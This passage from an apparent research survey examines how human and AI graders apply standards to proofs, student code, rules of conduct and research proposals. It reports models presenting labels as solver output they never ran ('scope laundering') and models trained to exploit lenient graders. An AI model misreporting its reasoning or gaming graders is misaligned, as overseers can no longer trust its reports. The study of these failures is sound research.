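| Open Proof Corpus | 13 people with olympiad backgrounds | Correct or incorrect | 90.4% of the proofs that two judges graded |
| Ma and colleagues | Experts with olympiad or university competition experience | 0 to 7 | Within one point on 87.5% of the proofs that more than one expert graded |
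| GTBench | 3 people experienced in grading graduate maths | Correct or incorrect | Kappa from 0.48 to 0.83, depending on the pair |

Two judges graded about a tenth of the Open Proof Corpus. From their 90.4% agreement, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, by solving

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p².

This assumes that every proof has one right label and that judges err independently. Across the whole dataset, 43% of proofs were correct. If that share was the same among the proofs with two verdicts, chance agreement would be 0.43² + 0.57² = 0.51. Kappa would then be about 0.80, well above the roughly 0.6 for trained annotators of captions and contracts.

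The judges marked less than 3% of proofs as uncertain, but they disagreed on almost 10% of those that two people graded. Most of the disagreements were therefore probably about proofs that neither judge had marked as uncertain. Like the judges who read insurance policies for Solan and colleagues, graders can be confident in a verdict that a colleague would reject.

The figure from Ma and colleagues is harder to interpret, because two graders count as agreeing even if one gives a proof with a small gap 6 and the other gives it 7. Experts who differed by more than a point discussed the proof until they settled on a score, so the final scores don't show where they initially disagreed.

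GTBench has only 11 graduate-level proof problems. Five models each answered them twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once without. The graders scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, then decided for themselves whether it counted as correct. Kappa averaged 0.68 across the three pairs of graders for answers without the instruction and 0.61 for answers with it. For one pair it fell from 0.77 to 0.48, although the problems were the same. Nader and colleagues conclude that even experts interpret the boundaries of partial credit differently. Graders could also count a 0.5 as either correct or incorrect, so two people could agree about a proof's merits and still give it opposite labels.

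### A shared standard or shared instructions?

The high agreement between judges in the Open Proof Corpus might mean mathematicians already share a standard for proofs. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and clearer rules would not have prevented them. This suggests the judges seldom disagreed about how much a proof may leave out.

But the judges had a lot of help reaching that position. Four of them first graded about 300 proofs in a pilot, and Dekoninck and colleagues used their questions to settle ambiguous cases in the guidelines. A coordinator reviewed disagreements throughout, and judges could decline to grade a proof they found too convoluted. For most of the project, they also saw an AI-written list of possible problems with each proof, including skipped steps. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the list didn't bring the judges' verdicts closer to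 those of the AI model that wrote it. It could still have brought the judges' verdicts closer to each other's, because they may have focused on the same lines.

Agreement of 90% shows that these judges could apply these rules consistently. A team using a harsher rule, such as failing any proof with an unproved step, might agree just as often but give many of the same proofs the opposite label. To find out whether the judges shared a standard before they saw the rules, researchers would need verdicts on the same proofs from people who had not seen them, including mathematicians who never took part in olympiads.

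GTBench's graders had less detailed rules and agreed less, as one would expect if instructions produce much of the agreement. But they also graded harder mathematics, and some of the answers were very long, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the material.

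## What standard do AI graders apply, and can instructions change it?

Detailed rules seem to help people agree about proofs. A developer can put the same kind of rules in an AI grader's prompt, but the grader may not apply them as a person would. Wang and colleagues gave five models strict definitions of entailment, and the models still filled gaps in contracts with their own assumptions. To predict an instruction's effect, a developer needs to know how the grader behaves without it.

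In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) compared seven AI graders, which researchers usually call judges, with 48 human experts. They collected 272 problems from ten fields of university mathematics and had five models write a proof for each. The experts, all of whom had at least taken doctoral courses, spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

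The possible marks were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and a proof needed at least 0.9 to pass. A proof that left a minor fact unexplained could still get 0.9 and pass, but a single logical error lowered the mark to 0.75, so the proof failed even if the error affected nothing else.

Graders sometimes have to guess what the writer meant before they can classify a flaw. In one problem, every group of exactly half the points in a network has many neighbours. A writer might apply that guarantee to a larger group. The step is easy to repair, because any larger group contains a group of exactly half the points and has at least as many neighbours. Under the rubric, the proof gets 0.9 if the writer clearly intends the repair, but 0.75 if they seem to think the guarantee covers larger groups directly.

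### Lenient on average, harsh in places

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to that rate, at 72.2%, followed by GPT-5.2 Pro at 74.1%. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%.

Similar pass rates can hide different verdicts. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. These errors partly cancel out:

0.677 × (1 − 0.123) + 0.323 × 0.396 = 0.722

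About 21% of DeepSeek-V3's verdicts still differed from the experts'. Its kappa with the experts works out to 0.50, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 0.28 for Llama 4 Maverick. The human judges in the Open Proof Corpus had a kappa of about 0.80 with each other, though on easier mathematics.

The judges' leniency also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average mark was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 marked 0.14 below the experts and Grok 4 0.15 below, although DeepSeek-V3 marked up to 0.20 above them in other fields. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept implicit steps in standard complex analysis calculations, whereas AI judges penalize them. The evidence for this field may be limited, since a check for solutions already online covered only six of its problems.

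AI graders sometimes gave generous marks for reasons other than missing an error. In one proof, GPT-5.2 Pro identified that a construction failed for a whole range of cases and that the fault was fundamental, but still gave the proof 0.5. It also gave up to 0.5 to submissions that experts marked 0 and that contained only the problem and an error message. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical notation, but notation density accounted for less than 3% of the variation in their marks. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the kinds of grading error are more informative than the exact rates.

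### Does a different rubric change the verdicts?

Gonzalez and colleagues gave the judges two rubrics for each problem. The expert rubric allows standard graduate-level theorems and lets writers skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course rubric penalises using advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' marks at 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course rubric. The average distance between its marks and theirs rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. The researchers call this "rubric insensitivity" and conclude that the model's own standard for a good proof largely overrides the instructions.

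The correlations are weak evidence for that, because correlation ignores uniform shifts. If a judge responded to a stricter rubric by lowering every mark by 0.1, its correlation with the experts would stay exactly the same. The average marks did in fact fall under the course rubric, whichever model had written the proofs. Verdicts moved in the expected direction too:

| Judge | Failed by experts, passed by judge: expert rubric | Course rubric | Passed by experts, failed by judge: expert rubric | Course rubric |
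|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 35.1% | 12.3% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | 34.4% | about 9% | 11.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | 72.1% | about 2% | 3.4% |

The two approximate figures follow from the judges' pass rates. All three judges became stricter, but no pass rate changed by more than 4.5 percentage points.

The design also made a large change unlikely. The experts marked only with the expert rubric, so a judge that followed the course rubric perfectly would have agreed with them less wherever the two rubrics differed. The rubrics are also often very similar. In the network problem, both give 0.9 or 0.75 for the missing step on nearly the same condition, and the course rubric mainly adds a ban on tools that the standard solution doesn't use. Both prompts told the judge to be a "strict academic evaluator", so the experiment never varied that instruction.

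### A harsher grader in a proof course

An AI grader in an undergraduate course erred in the opposite direction. For *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini mark 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question, using the course's rubric and the instructor's solution. A graduate and an undergraduate teaching assistant marked the same answers. The two assistants agreed on the quality of the solution 87% of the time. The model's verdict matched the graduate assistant's 67% of the time and the undergraduate's 63%.

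o3-mini often found real mistakes but penalised them more heavily than the assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for taking a different route from the instructor's. The assistants knew the course's conventions. The model apparently had to work from the rubric and one full solution, so it may have been strict partly because nobody had told it what students could take for granted. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend writing such conventions down where the model can use them.

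Agreement was lowest on the last part of the question, where the model matched each assistant only 33% of the time, while the assistants matched each other 93% of the time. That part builds on the earlier ones, so a grader has to decide how much to penalise a student again for an earlier mistake. These results come from one question, one course and one small model, and may not hold for others.

### When an instruction withholds credit

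Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, directly tested the effect of instructions on AI graders. They had AI models mark the code that 570 students wrote for a 35-point computer vision exam. Marking code differs from checking a proof, but both require the grader to decide which mistakes to forgive. Two people had marked every student's work, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average.

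The ordinary prompt already told the model to be a "strict but fair teaching assistant". A harsher version called it a "HARSH teaching assistant" and told it to award the lowest defensible score for incomplete, faulty or off-rubric work and to "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." Under the harsher version, 14 of 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were off by at least 8 points on average, and three of the models gave almost everyone zero.

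The policies caused most of the increase in error, rather than the harsh tone. When Habibullah and colleagues kept both policies and changed only the adjective, to "strict", "rigorous" or "fair", the average error changed by about one or two points, in no consistent direction. When they tested the parts separately on three models, calling the grader harsh without either policy changed the error by less than two points, while the ban on partial credit alone made two of the models stop grading.

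That ban contradicted the rubric, which awarded partial credit. In two sets of results that the researchers read by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions marked zero had explanations listing partial credit. A developer who kept only the scores would not have seen the contradiction. The contradiction can't fully account for the problem, though, because removing the detailed breakdown of marks from the prompt made it worse.

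The leading closed models changed much less. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

On a second exam, in machine learning, the harsher prompt made ten of the 17 open models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most of the models had been too generous on this exam. If a grader's marks are b points too high and an instruction lowers them by c points, the new error is b − c, so the error shrinks only if c is less than 2b. The same instruction can help on one exam and hurt on another, so an improvement doesn't mean that the model has learned the human graders' standard.

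Training worked more reliably than prompt wording. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open models on about 3,900 human-marked examples from the two exams. The models then agreed with the human graders at least as well as another human grader would, and harsh prompts changed their average error by at most 0.32 points. A grader trained this way takes its standard from whoever marked the examples. A developer with a good reason to ask for stricter marking might not be able to get it through a prompt.

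### What could reconcile the results?

The judges in the university study passed too many proofs, while o3-mini marked students too harshly. The studies used different models and different mathematics, and compared them with different people, any of which could explain the contrast. But one tendency would account for much of both results. AI graders may give too much weight to whether a proof spells out its steps:

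| Proof | Human grader | AI grader that favours explicit steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, with every step written out | Passes it | Passes it |
| Sound, with routine steps left out | Passes it | Marks it down |
| Every step written out, but one is false | Fails it | Passes it if the error is hard to see |

The students sometimes skipped steps, which would put their work in the middle row. Models asked for a rigorous proof probably skip fewer, so more of their failures would belong in the bottom row. The harsh marks in complex analysis also fit the middle row. However, this does not explain why o3-mini punished real mistakes more heavily than the teaching assistants did. A direct test would be to give the same graders two copies of a sound proof, one with a routine step deleted and the other with a step made false.

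How closely AI graders agree with experts also depends on what the grader is given and how researchers measure agreement. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro reference solutions and marking guidelines for 60 olympiad-style problems, then compared its average marks for 14 AI systems with the experts' averages. The correlation was 0.96 on the easier half of the problems and 0.93 on the harder half. In a separate test, models sorted individual proofs into four categories without a reference solution or guidelines. The best model, o3, chose the experts' category 54% of the time.

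Someone comparing AI systems can tolerate some grading errors more easily than someone who uses each mark as a training label, partly because the comparison uses average marks. If a grader's errors on 30 proofs are independent, the typical error in the average is smaller than the typical error on one proof by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. A grader that is too strict by the same amount on every proof can still rank the systems correctly, because it lowers every system's average equally.

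Luong and colleagues found that even with the extra material, the grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct but unconventional proofs. A reference solution gives the grader something to check against, but the grader can end up accepting only that approach, as o3-mini sometimes did.

### Reading rules of conduct

AI graders also judge whether an answer follows a written rule. In constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic, a model decides which of two answers better follows a principle from a list called a constitution, and its choices serve as preference labels. To choose, the model must work out what the principle requires in that conversation.

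He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open models then judged whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, as Choi did for NLI labels. Entropy is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. A rule's score is its average entropy over all the conversations.

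On 20 of the 56 rules, the judges disagreed in more than half of the conversations. Some of this disagreement was probably because the rule had little to do with the conversation. Suppose a rule says an answer must recognise a right to equality, and the answer is a soup recipe. One judge might pass the recipe because it offends nobody, and another might fail it because it doesn't mention equality.

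One of the five most disputed rules requires an answer to minimise assumptions about the user that the dialogue does not explicitly support. This rule concerns inference because it limits the background assumptions a model may add. The judges often disagreed about whether an answer had followed it.

He and colleagues also told the judges to read each rule either narrowly, by its text, or broadly, by its purpose, which resembles the split between textualist and purposivist lawyers. When the two instructions produced opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which verdict the model gave with neither instruction. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, but most leaned towards the narrow reading on a few rules, including a rule against offending non-western cultural traditions.

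A broad reading can be lenient or strict, depending on the rule. If a rubric requires the policy to support every claim, a grader who reads that requirement broadly might accept the claim that Ana is not allowed to take a laptop home, because the company presumably wanted to limit who could. But a grader who reads a ban on harmful answers broadly would reject more answers than one who reads it narrowly.

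The researchers added ten strategies based on legal canons and tested all twelve on the five rules that had divided the judges most. Naming a strategy usually reduced disagreement, and for every rule, entropy was highest or nearly highest when no strategy was given. The number of strategies that helped varied by rule, from a few to many. Strategies may help less on rules that judges already read the same way.

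Rewriting a rule could reduce disagreement further. The original rule on torture requires answers to "discourage and oppose" it, and the revised one requires them not to "promote or condone" it. When one model judged answers using each of the twelve strategies in turn, the average entropy fell from 0.265 under the original rule to 0.027 under the revised one. The revised rule is easier to apply partly because it requires less. A soup recipe, for example, clearly doesn't promote torture, even though it doesn't oppose it. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Still, He and colleagues warn that more consistent verdicts may not be the ones the rule's author intended.

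### Three judges and one specification

More capable models also disagree about rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models check 5,000 answers against OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35.5% for o3. Pairs of models agreed between 68% and 77% of the time, and kappa across all three was 0.42. The researchers designed the questions to force a choice between two values, so agreement on everyday questions is probably higher.

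Claude 4 Sonnet flagged the most answers, but it wasn't always the strictest judge. In one case, a user asked for and received a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. o3 accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it as less accurate for leaving out well-established theories. The two graders differed on whether an omission can make an answer inaccurate, which is a little like the dispute over whether "some" means "not all". o3 was stricter about an answer explaining how a bank might assess loans, which it flagged for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it as educational.

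How a developer combines the judges' verdicts also affects strictness. Zhang and colleagues studied questions that five OpenAI models had answered very differently. The judges flagged all five answers on 9.7% of these questions by majority vote, and on 49.4% when a single objection was enough to flag an answer.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found more stable differences between judges. Three judges applied rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 tended to be the strictest and Gemini 2.0 Flash the most permissive. For the same model and set of rules, two judges' acceptance rates could differ by more than nine percentage points.

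In one case, all three judges rejected answers that most people would want. A user whose friend was lying unconscious beside a pool asked for detailed CPR instructions, and three models provided them. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but it should also give a disclaimer and keep to generic advice. The judges marked the answers non-compliant because the instructions were too detailed and the disclaimers too weak. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges followed the wording of the rule rather than its spirit.

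This is the opposite of the broad readings that He and colleagues found. The wording of the rules may explain the difference, since a judge can apply a specific demand for a disclaimer literally but has to interpret what "minimize overall threats to humanity" covers.

Anthropic has since replaced its list of standalone principles with a document that explains why Claude should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases (announced in *Claude's new constitution*, January 2026). Giving reasons encourages a judge to interpret a rule by its purpose. If OpenAI's rule had explained that bad medical advice can injure people, a judge could have weighed that risk against the danger of leaving an unconscious person without help. Judges might still disagree about which purpose matters most, as with the ban on vehicles in the park.

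### Agreement among judges and correctness

Gonzalez and colleagues recommend combining several AI judges because a model's apparent ability can depend heavily on which one marks it. Voting helps most when the judges make different mistakes and are usually right. Suppose three judges each pass 38% of flawed proofs, as GPT-5.2 Pro did under the expert rubric. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them pass a flawed proof is

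3 × 0.38² × 0.62 + 0.38³ = 0.32.

Voting among three graders cuts the error rate only from 38% to 32%. If all three overlook the same flaws, voting doesn't help, and their agreement may give the developer false confidence.

To check the judges, a developer needs a standard. A false step in a proof is false for every reader, but whether a writer may skip a step depends on the intended reader. The teaching assistants could therefore be right to accept proofs that o3-mini marked down. For a rule of conduct, the best standard may be what the people who wrote it meant.

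Asking a few people to apply a rule may not show whether an AI judge has read it correctly. Ahmed and colleagues had three paid annotators judge 60 answers against OpenAI's rules. Kappa was 0.23 for the pair that agreed most and close to zero for the other two. Most of the answers complied, which pushes kappa down. Even so, when annotators agree this little, an AI judge's agreement with one of them is weak evidence that either has read the rule correctly.

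## What does an unstated standard do to the oversight of long reasoning?

Someone who checks a long argument applies a standard of inference again at every step, so two readers who seldom disagree about a single step can still disagree about most whole arguments. Suppose an argument has n steps and fails if the reader rejects any of them. If the reader accepts each step with probability a, and their decisions about different steps are independent, they accept the whole argument with probability

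a^n.

Suppose a lenient reader has a = 0.99, a strict reader has a = 0.95, and the lenient reader accepts every step that the strict one accepts.

| Steps | Lenient reader accepts the argument | Strict reader accepts the argument | Opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 4% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 31% |
| 40 | 67% | 13% | 54% |
| 100 | 37% | 1% | 36% |

These readers disagree most often on arguments of about 40 steps. Both reject nearly all arguments that are much longer. A developer who compared their labels step by step would find 96% agreement and might not investigate further, although kappa would be only 0.32.

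The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose neither reader objects to anything in three quarters of the arguments, and all the disputed steps fall in the remaining quarter. There the strict reader accepts 80% of steps and the lenient reader 96%, which keeps their overall averages at 95% and 99%. With 40 steps, they now accept 75% and 80% of whole arguments, so the gap between them shrinks to about five percentage points. Without any assumption about where the rejections fall, a reader who accepts 95% of steps could accept anywhere from none to 95% of the arguments.

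Real rejections probably cluster to some extent. A reader who won't let a writer skip routine algebra will object repeatedly to one proof and never to another, whereas lapses of attention are likely to be spread more evenly. To measure the clustering, a developer would need two people to label every step of the same long solutions. Most solutions in PRM800K don't have labels for every step, because annotators usually stopped at the first step they rejected.

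Length also causes problems when a single reader applies the same threshold to every step. Suppose the reader's threshold t is 0.95 and each step in a 40-step argument is 98% likely to be right, given that the earlier ones are. Every step passes, but the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98^40, or about 45%. The steps don't have to be independent for this calculation to hold, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the reader would need each step to be about 99.87% likely. A standard that suits a two-line inference from a news story is therefore far too loose for a long argument built from similar inferences.

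### What training against a grader would favour

People can't read everything that models now write. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note that human evaluation costs more as reasoning gets longer, and that the reward models and AI graders used in its place are only proxies for what developers want. A model trained against a proxy can learn to exploit the proxy's mistakes.

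Suppose a model working on a hard problem writes a sound proof 10% of the time, writes a proof with a well-hidden gap 60% of the time, and otherwise reports that it has no proof. A lenient grader passes every sound proof and 40% of the flawed ones, close to the rate at which GPT-5.2 Pro passes flawed university proofs. The grader rewards sound proofs in 10% of attempts and flawed ones in 24%, so 71% of the rewarded proofs have a gap. Training makes rewarded outputs more common, so the gaps this grader misses become the most common. If a stricter grader still passed every sound proof but only 5% of the flawed ones, 23% of the rewarded proofs would have a gap.

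Strict graders also create an incentive to spell out steps that the intended reader could easily fill in, though this only sometimes raises the chance of acceptance. If the grader accepts a step 95% of the time, splitting it in two helps only if each half passes more than about 97.5% of the time. At 98% per half, splitting every step of a 40-step argument raises its chance of acceptance from 13% to 20%. If the extra lines mostly give the grader more to object to, the shorter version does better.

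A strict reader can also give a model an incentive to avoid reaching a conclusion. Suppose an accepted argument earns 1 point, a rejected one earns nothing, and saying that the question remains open earns 0.3. Under the independence assumption, a 40-step argument earns an average of 0.67 points from the lenient reader and 0.13 from the strict one. A model trained on the strict reader's judgments would learn to say that the question is open, even if its arguments were sound. If saying so earned nothing, the model would still have a reason to offer an argument.

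Researchers have observed the grading errors behind these predictions. AI judges passed many flawed university proofs, and o3-mini marked students down for skipping steps that their course let them skip. But those studies graded finished work and didn't train a model against the graders, so they don't test the predicted effects on a trained model.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user intended. This is one commentator's informal impression, and it doesn't show that lenient grading in training was the cause.

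The closest evidence on refusals comes from the Australian legal project. Training a scorer on explicit rules made it much more likely to prefer a refusal when the passages lacked the answer. Refusing was correct in those cases, so the result shows that training can change how a scorer rates refusals. It does not show that strict grading makes models refuse too often.

### What a formal checker settles

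A developer can avoid disputes about individual steps by requiring proofs that software can check. The checker applies fixed rules to every line, so it doesn't matter whether a reader would find a step obvious. People still have to decide whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original question.

Ana's case shows how much can depend on that decision. Let S(x) mean that x has signed the form and M(x) that x may take a laptop home. Someone could translate the policy in either of two ways:

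- ∀x (S(x) → M(x)): everyone who has signed may take a laptop.
- ∀x (M(x) → S(x)): only people who have signed may take a laptop.

Given ¬S(Ana), the second formula entails ¬M(Ana) and the first doesn't. A checker would certify the proof from the second formula, and its result wouldn't show that the company never wrote "only". The plain reader and the logician would still disagree, now about which formula to give the checker.

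This is still useful because a reader might have to approve only one statement and two definitions instead of 40 steps. If the strict reader accepts each with probability 0.95, independently of the others, they accept all three 86% of the time. But an error in any one of them can make the whole proof irrelevant to the original question.

Wang and colleagues document a case in which a language model translated a contract clause and a hypothesis into first-order logic and added several axioms that the clause doesn't support. The clause requires either party to return "any and all materials" on request. The hypothesis is that the receiving party may keep some confidential information even after returning or destroying it. The added axioms included permissions and survival clauses, which keep duties in force after an agreement ends. A solver given these axioms will reason correctly, but from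 terms that aren't in the contract.

The instructions were partly responsible, because they told the model to write out assumptions from the legal context as logical statements. A contracts lawyer might find some of those assumptions reasonable, but a person who saw only the solver's verdict wouldn't know the model had made them.

Translating the formula back into ordinary language and comparing the result with the original can catch such changes. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work on this check doesn't establish which unstated assumptions are justified. A translator that always reads "may" as "only … may" could pass the check, because it would make the same change in both directions.

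### Formal answers without formal reasoning

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of labelling their 610 contract items. In the first, a model labelled the text directly from the guidelines. In the second, the model translated the text into logic and then labelled it. In the third, the solver Z3 determined the label from the model's translation.

| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, model reasoning over logic | Accuracy, solver | Solver called neutral items entailed | Solver called entailed items neutral |
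|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 1.1% | 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 8.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 12.6% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 11.3% | 27.3% |

The last two columns give errors as shares of all items. The solver was more conservative than the models were when they labelled the text directly. Neutral items mislabelled as entailments made up 12% to 30% of all items under direct labelling, depending on the model, and 1% to 13% with the solver. The opposite error, labelling entailments as neutral, was more common with the solver for every model.

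A conservative label can be wrong even by the strict definitions. The solver can miss an entailment just because the translation left out that "Recipient" and "Receiving Party" are the same company. Labelling everything neutral would have scored 48%, more than the solver scored with DeepSeek's or Llama's translations.

Some of these failures have nothing to do with logic. Even after three rounds of repairs, 23.6% of DeepSeek's solver programs and 28.7% of Llama's were unusable. The figures for Claude are also inconsistent. None of its programs were invalid, and its listed solver errors add up to only 12% of items. That would put its accuracy with the solver at 88%, higher than the 83% it reached by reasoning over the logic itself. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that Claude's own reasoning was more accurate than the solver.

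In the second approach, the models often presented a label as the result of formal reasoning they hadn't run. For example, a model would answer "entailment" or "contradiction" when running the code gave "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering" and report rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when its invalid inputs are excluded.

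The paper describes the models' task both as running the solver and as reasoning directly over the formal version. If models were only supposed to reason directly, it was fine for them to give a label without running any code, but still wrong to present it as the solver's result. Models also missed conclusions that the solver correctly found, though much less often, in 0.7% to 4.4% of cases.

This is a problem for anyone overseeing a model, because a reader who sees the formulas and the word "entailment" will reasonably assume a strict standard, under which the conclusion needs no further assumptions. The developer can guard against this by running the code separately and recording the solver's output instead of the model's account of it.

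Wang and colleagues also propose using the solver to find the smallest set of extra axioms that would change a neutral label, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. In Ana's case, the solver might return the single assumption that nobody may take a laptop home without signing. The lawyer could then rule on that assumption without first listing every relevant background fact.

### Can a model tell which items people would dispute?

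If people can check only a small part of a model's reasoning, a developer might ask another model to predict where annotators would disagree and send those items to a person. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models predict such disagreement. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The R1 models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers software can check, such as maths problems.

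For each item, the models estimated the share p of annotators who would give a positive label. The researchers measured the average distance between the true share and the estimate p̂:

average of |p − p̂|.

They also built a set of highly disputed items for each dataset, on which at least two annotators, and between a third and a half of the total, disagreed with the majority. The models trained on verifiable rewards came closer to the human split in 18% of comparisons on these items, compared with 62% on randomly chosen items, where people mostly agreed.

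This weakens automatic flagging because these models' estimates compare worst on the items that most need human review. Suppose three of five annotators accept a step, so p is 0.6, but a model predicts 0.95. A developer who sends items for human review only when the predicted minority is at least a third would miss this one, because its predicted minority is 5%. Training that always rewards a single right answer might encourage such lopsided estimates, although other differences between the models could also contribute.

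The paper also measures whether a model predicts more disagreement on the items where people disagree more, which is closer to what flagging requires. On the random items, the models trained on verifiable rewards did better than the ordinary models in 40% of comparisons, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The result on disputed items is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that flagging fails.

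The tasks were detecting hate speech, classifying emotions and judging how helpful chatbot answers were, so they didn't directly test judgments about what follows from a text. The models also dated from early 2025 or earlier. A developer would need to repeat the test with current models on items like Ana's.

In 98% of comparisons on disputed items, asking a model directly for the percentage of annotators who would say yes worked better than sampling ten answers and counting them. Step-by-step reasoning also helped ordinary chat models on these items, so reasoning isn't harmful in itself. Forcing the models trained on verifiable rewards to reason for longer didn't significantly improve their results on these items. For the chatbot answers, showing a model five labelled examples moved its estimates further from the human split in every comparison.

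### Judging work that has no checkable steps

A long research project starts with a choice of what to work on, and no solver can check that choice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to research questions. Researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

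Before the discussions, researchers agreed about 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% among preferences that people held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

Four researchers assessed each set of proposals in two pairs, and each pair held its own discussion. The agreement figures compare one pair's preferences with the other's, so the gain from discussion doesn't simply reflect two people talking each other into the same view. One of the researchers explained in reply to comments on *TASTE* that when people reported weak or medium confidence, agreement stayed around chance even after discussion. In the discussion transcripts, some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose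 because someone had misread the proposal.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. It matched them on 69% of 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it matched the experts on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question focus too much on how well each one answers it. Such a model may be following a reasonable standard that differs from the experts'.

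Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance, although both score near the top on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's 60% is weak evidence that it can do the task.

The researchers labelled the pairs of proposals after a discussion, and the test leaves out pairs on which they were unsure or saw little difference, so the human figure of 77% doesn't measure how well one expert would do alone on an ordinary pair. The models had no discussion, and in the same exchange of comments the researcher accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Experts may not share a standard that a model could match on the pairs the test left out.

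Developers can sometimes choose tasks that don't depend on this kind of judgement. Anthropic built automated researchers that each try to reduce one known failure in a model. It considers this work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. On tasks harder to supervise, human reviewers could misjudge an automated researcher's work and let its mistakes through.

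Another option is to train models on an institution's past decisions. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that eleven leading models barely beat chance at rating research pitches in management, and that fine-tuning on journals' publication decisions produced much better judgements. A model trained this way learns the editors' standard from what journals publish, without anyone having to write it down.

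## Who should set the standard, and how can a label record it?

Suppose an AI model summarises the lease for a flat. One clause reads "The tenant may keep one cat", and no other clause concerns animals. The summary includes the line "You can't keep a dog." The tenant and the tenant's lawyer will both read this line. The landlord runs a compliance program that turns the summary into a list of rules and sends a warning to any tenant who seems to be breaking one.

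Suppose too that local law lets tenants do whatever their lease doesn't forbid. The line then gets a different NLI label on each reading:

| Reading | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Entailment | Nobody would bother to permit one cat if every pet were welcome |
| Legal | Contradiction | The lease doesn't forbid dogs, so the tenant may keep one |
| Formal | Neutral | The clause could be true whether or not the tenant may keep a dog |

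The philosophical arguments about logic don't make any of these readings right for every task, so someone has to choose between them.

### Five possible authorities

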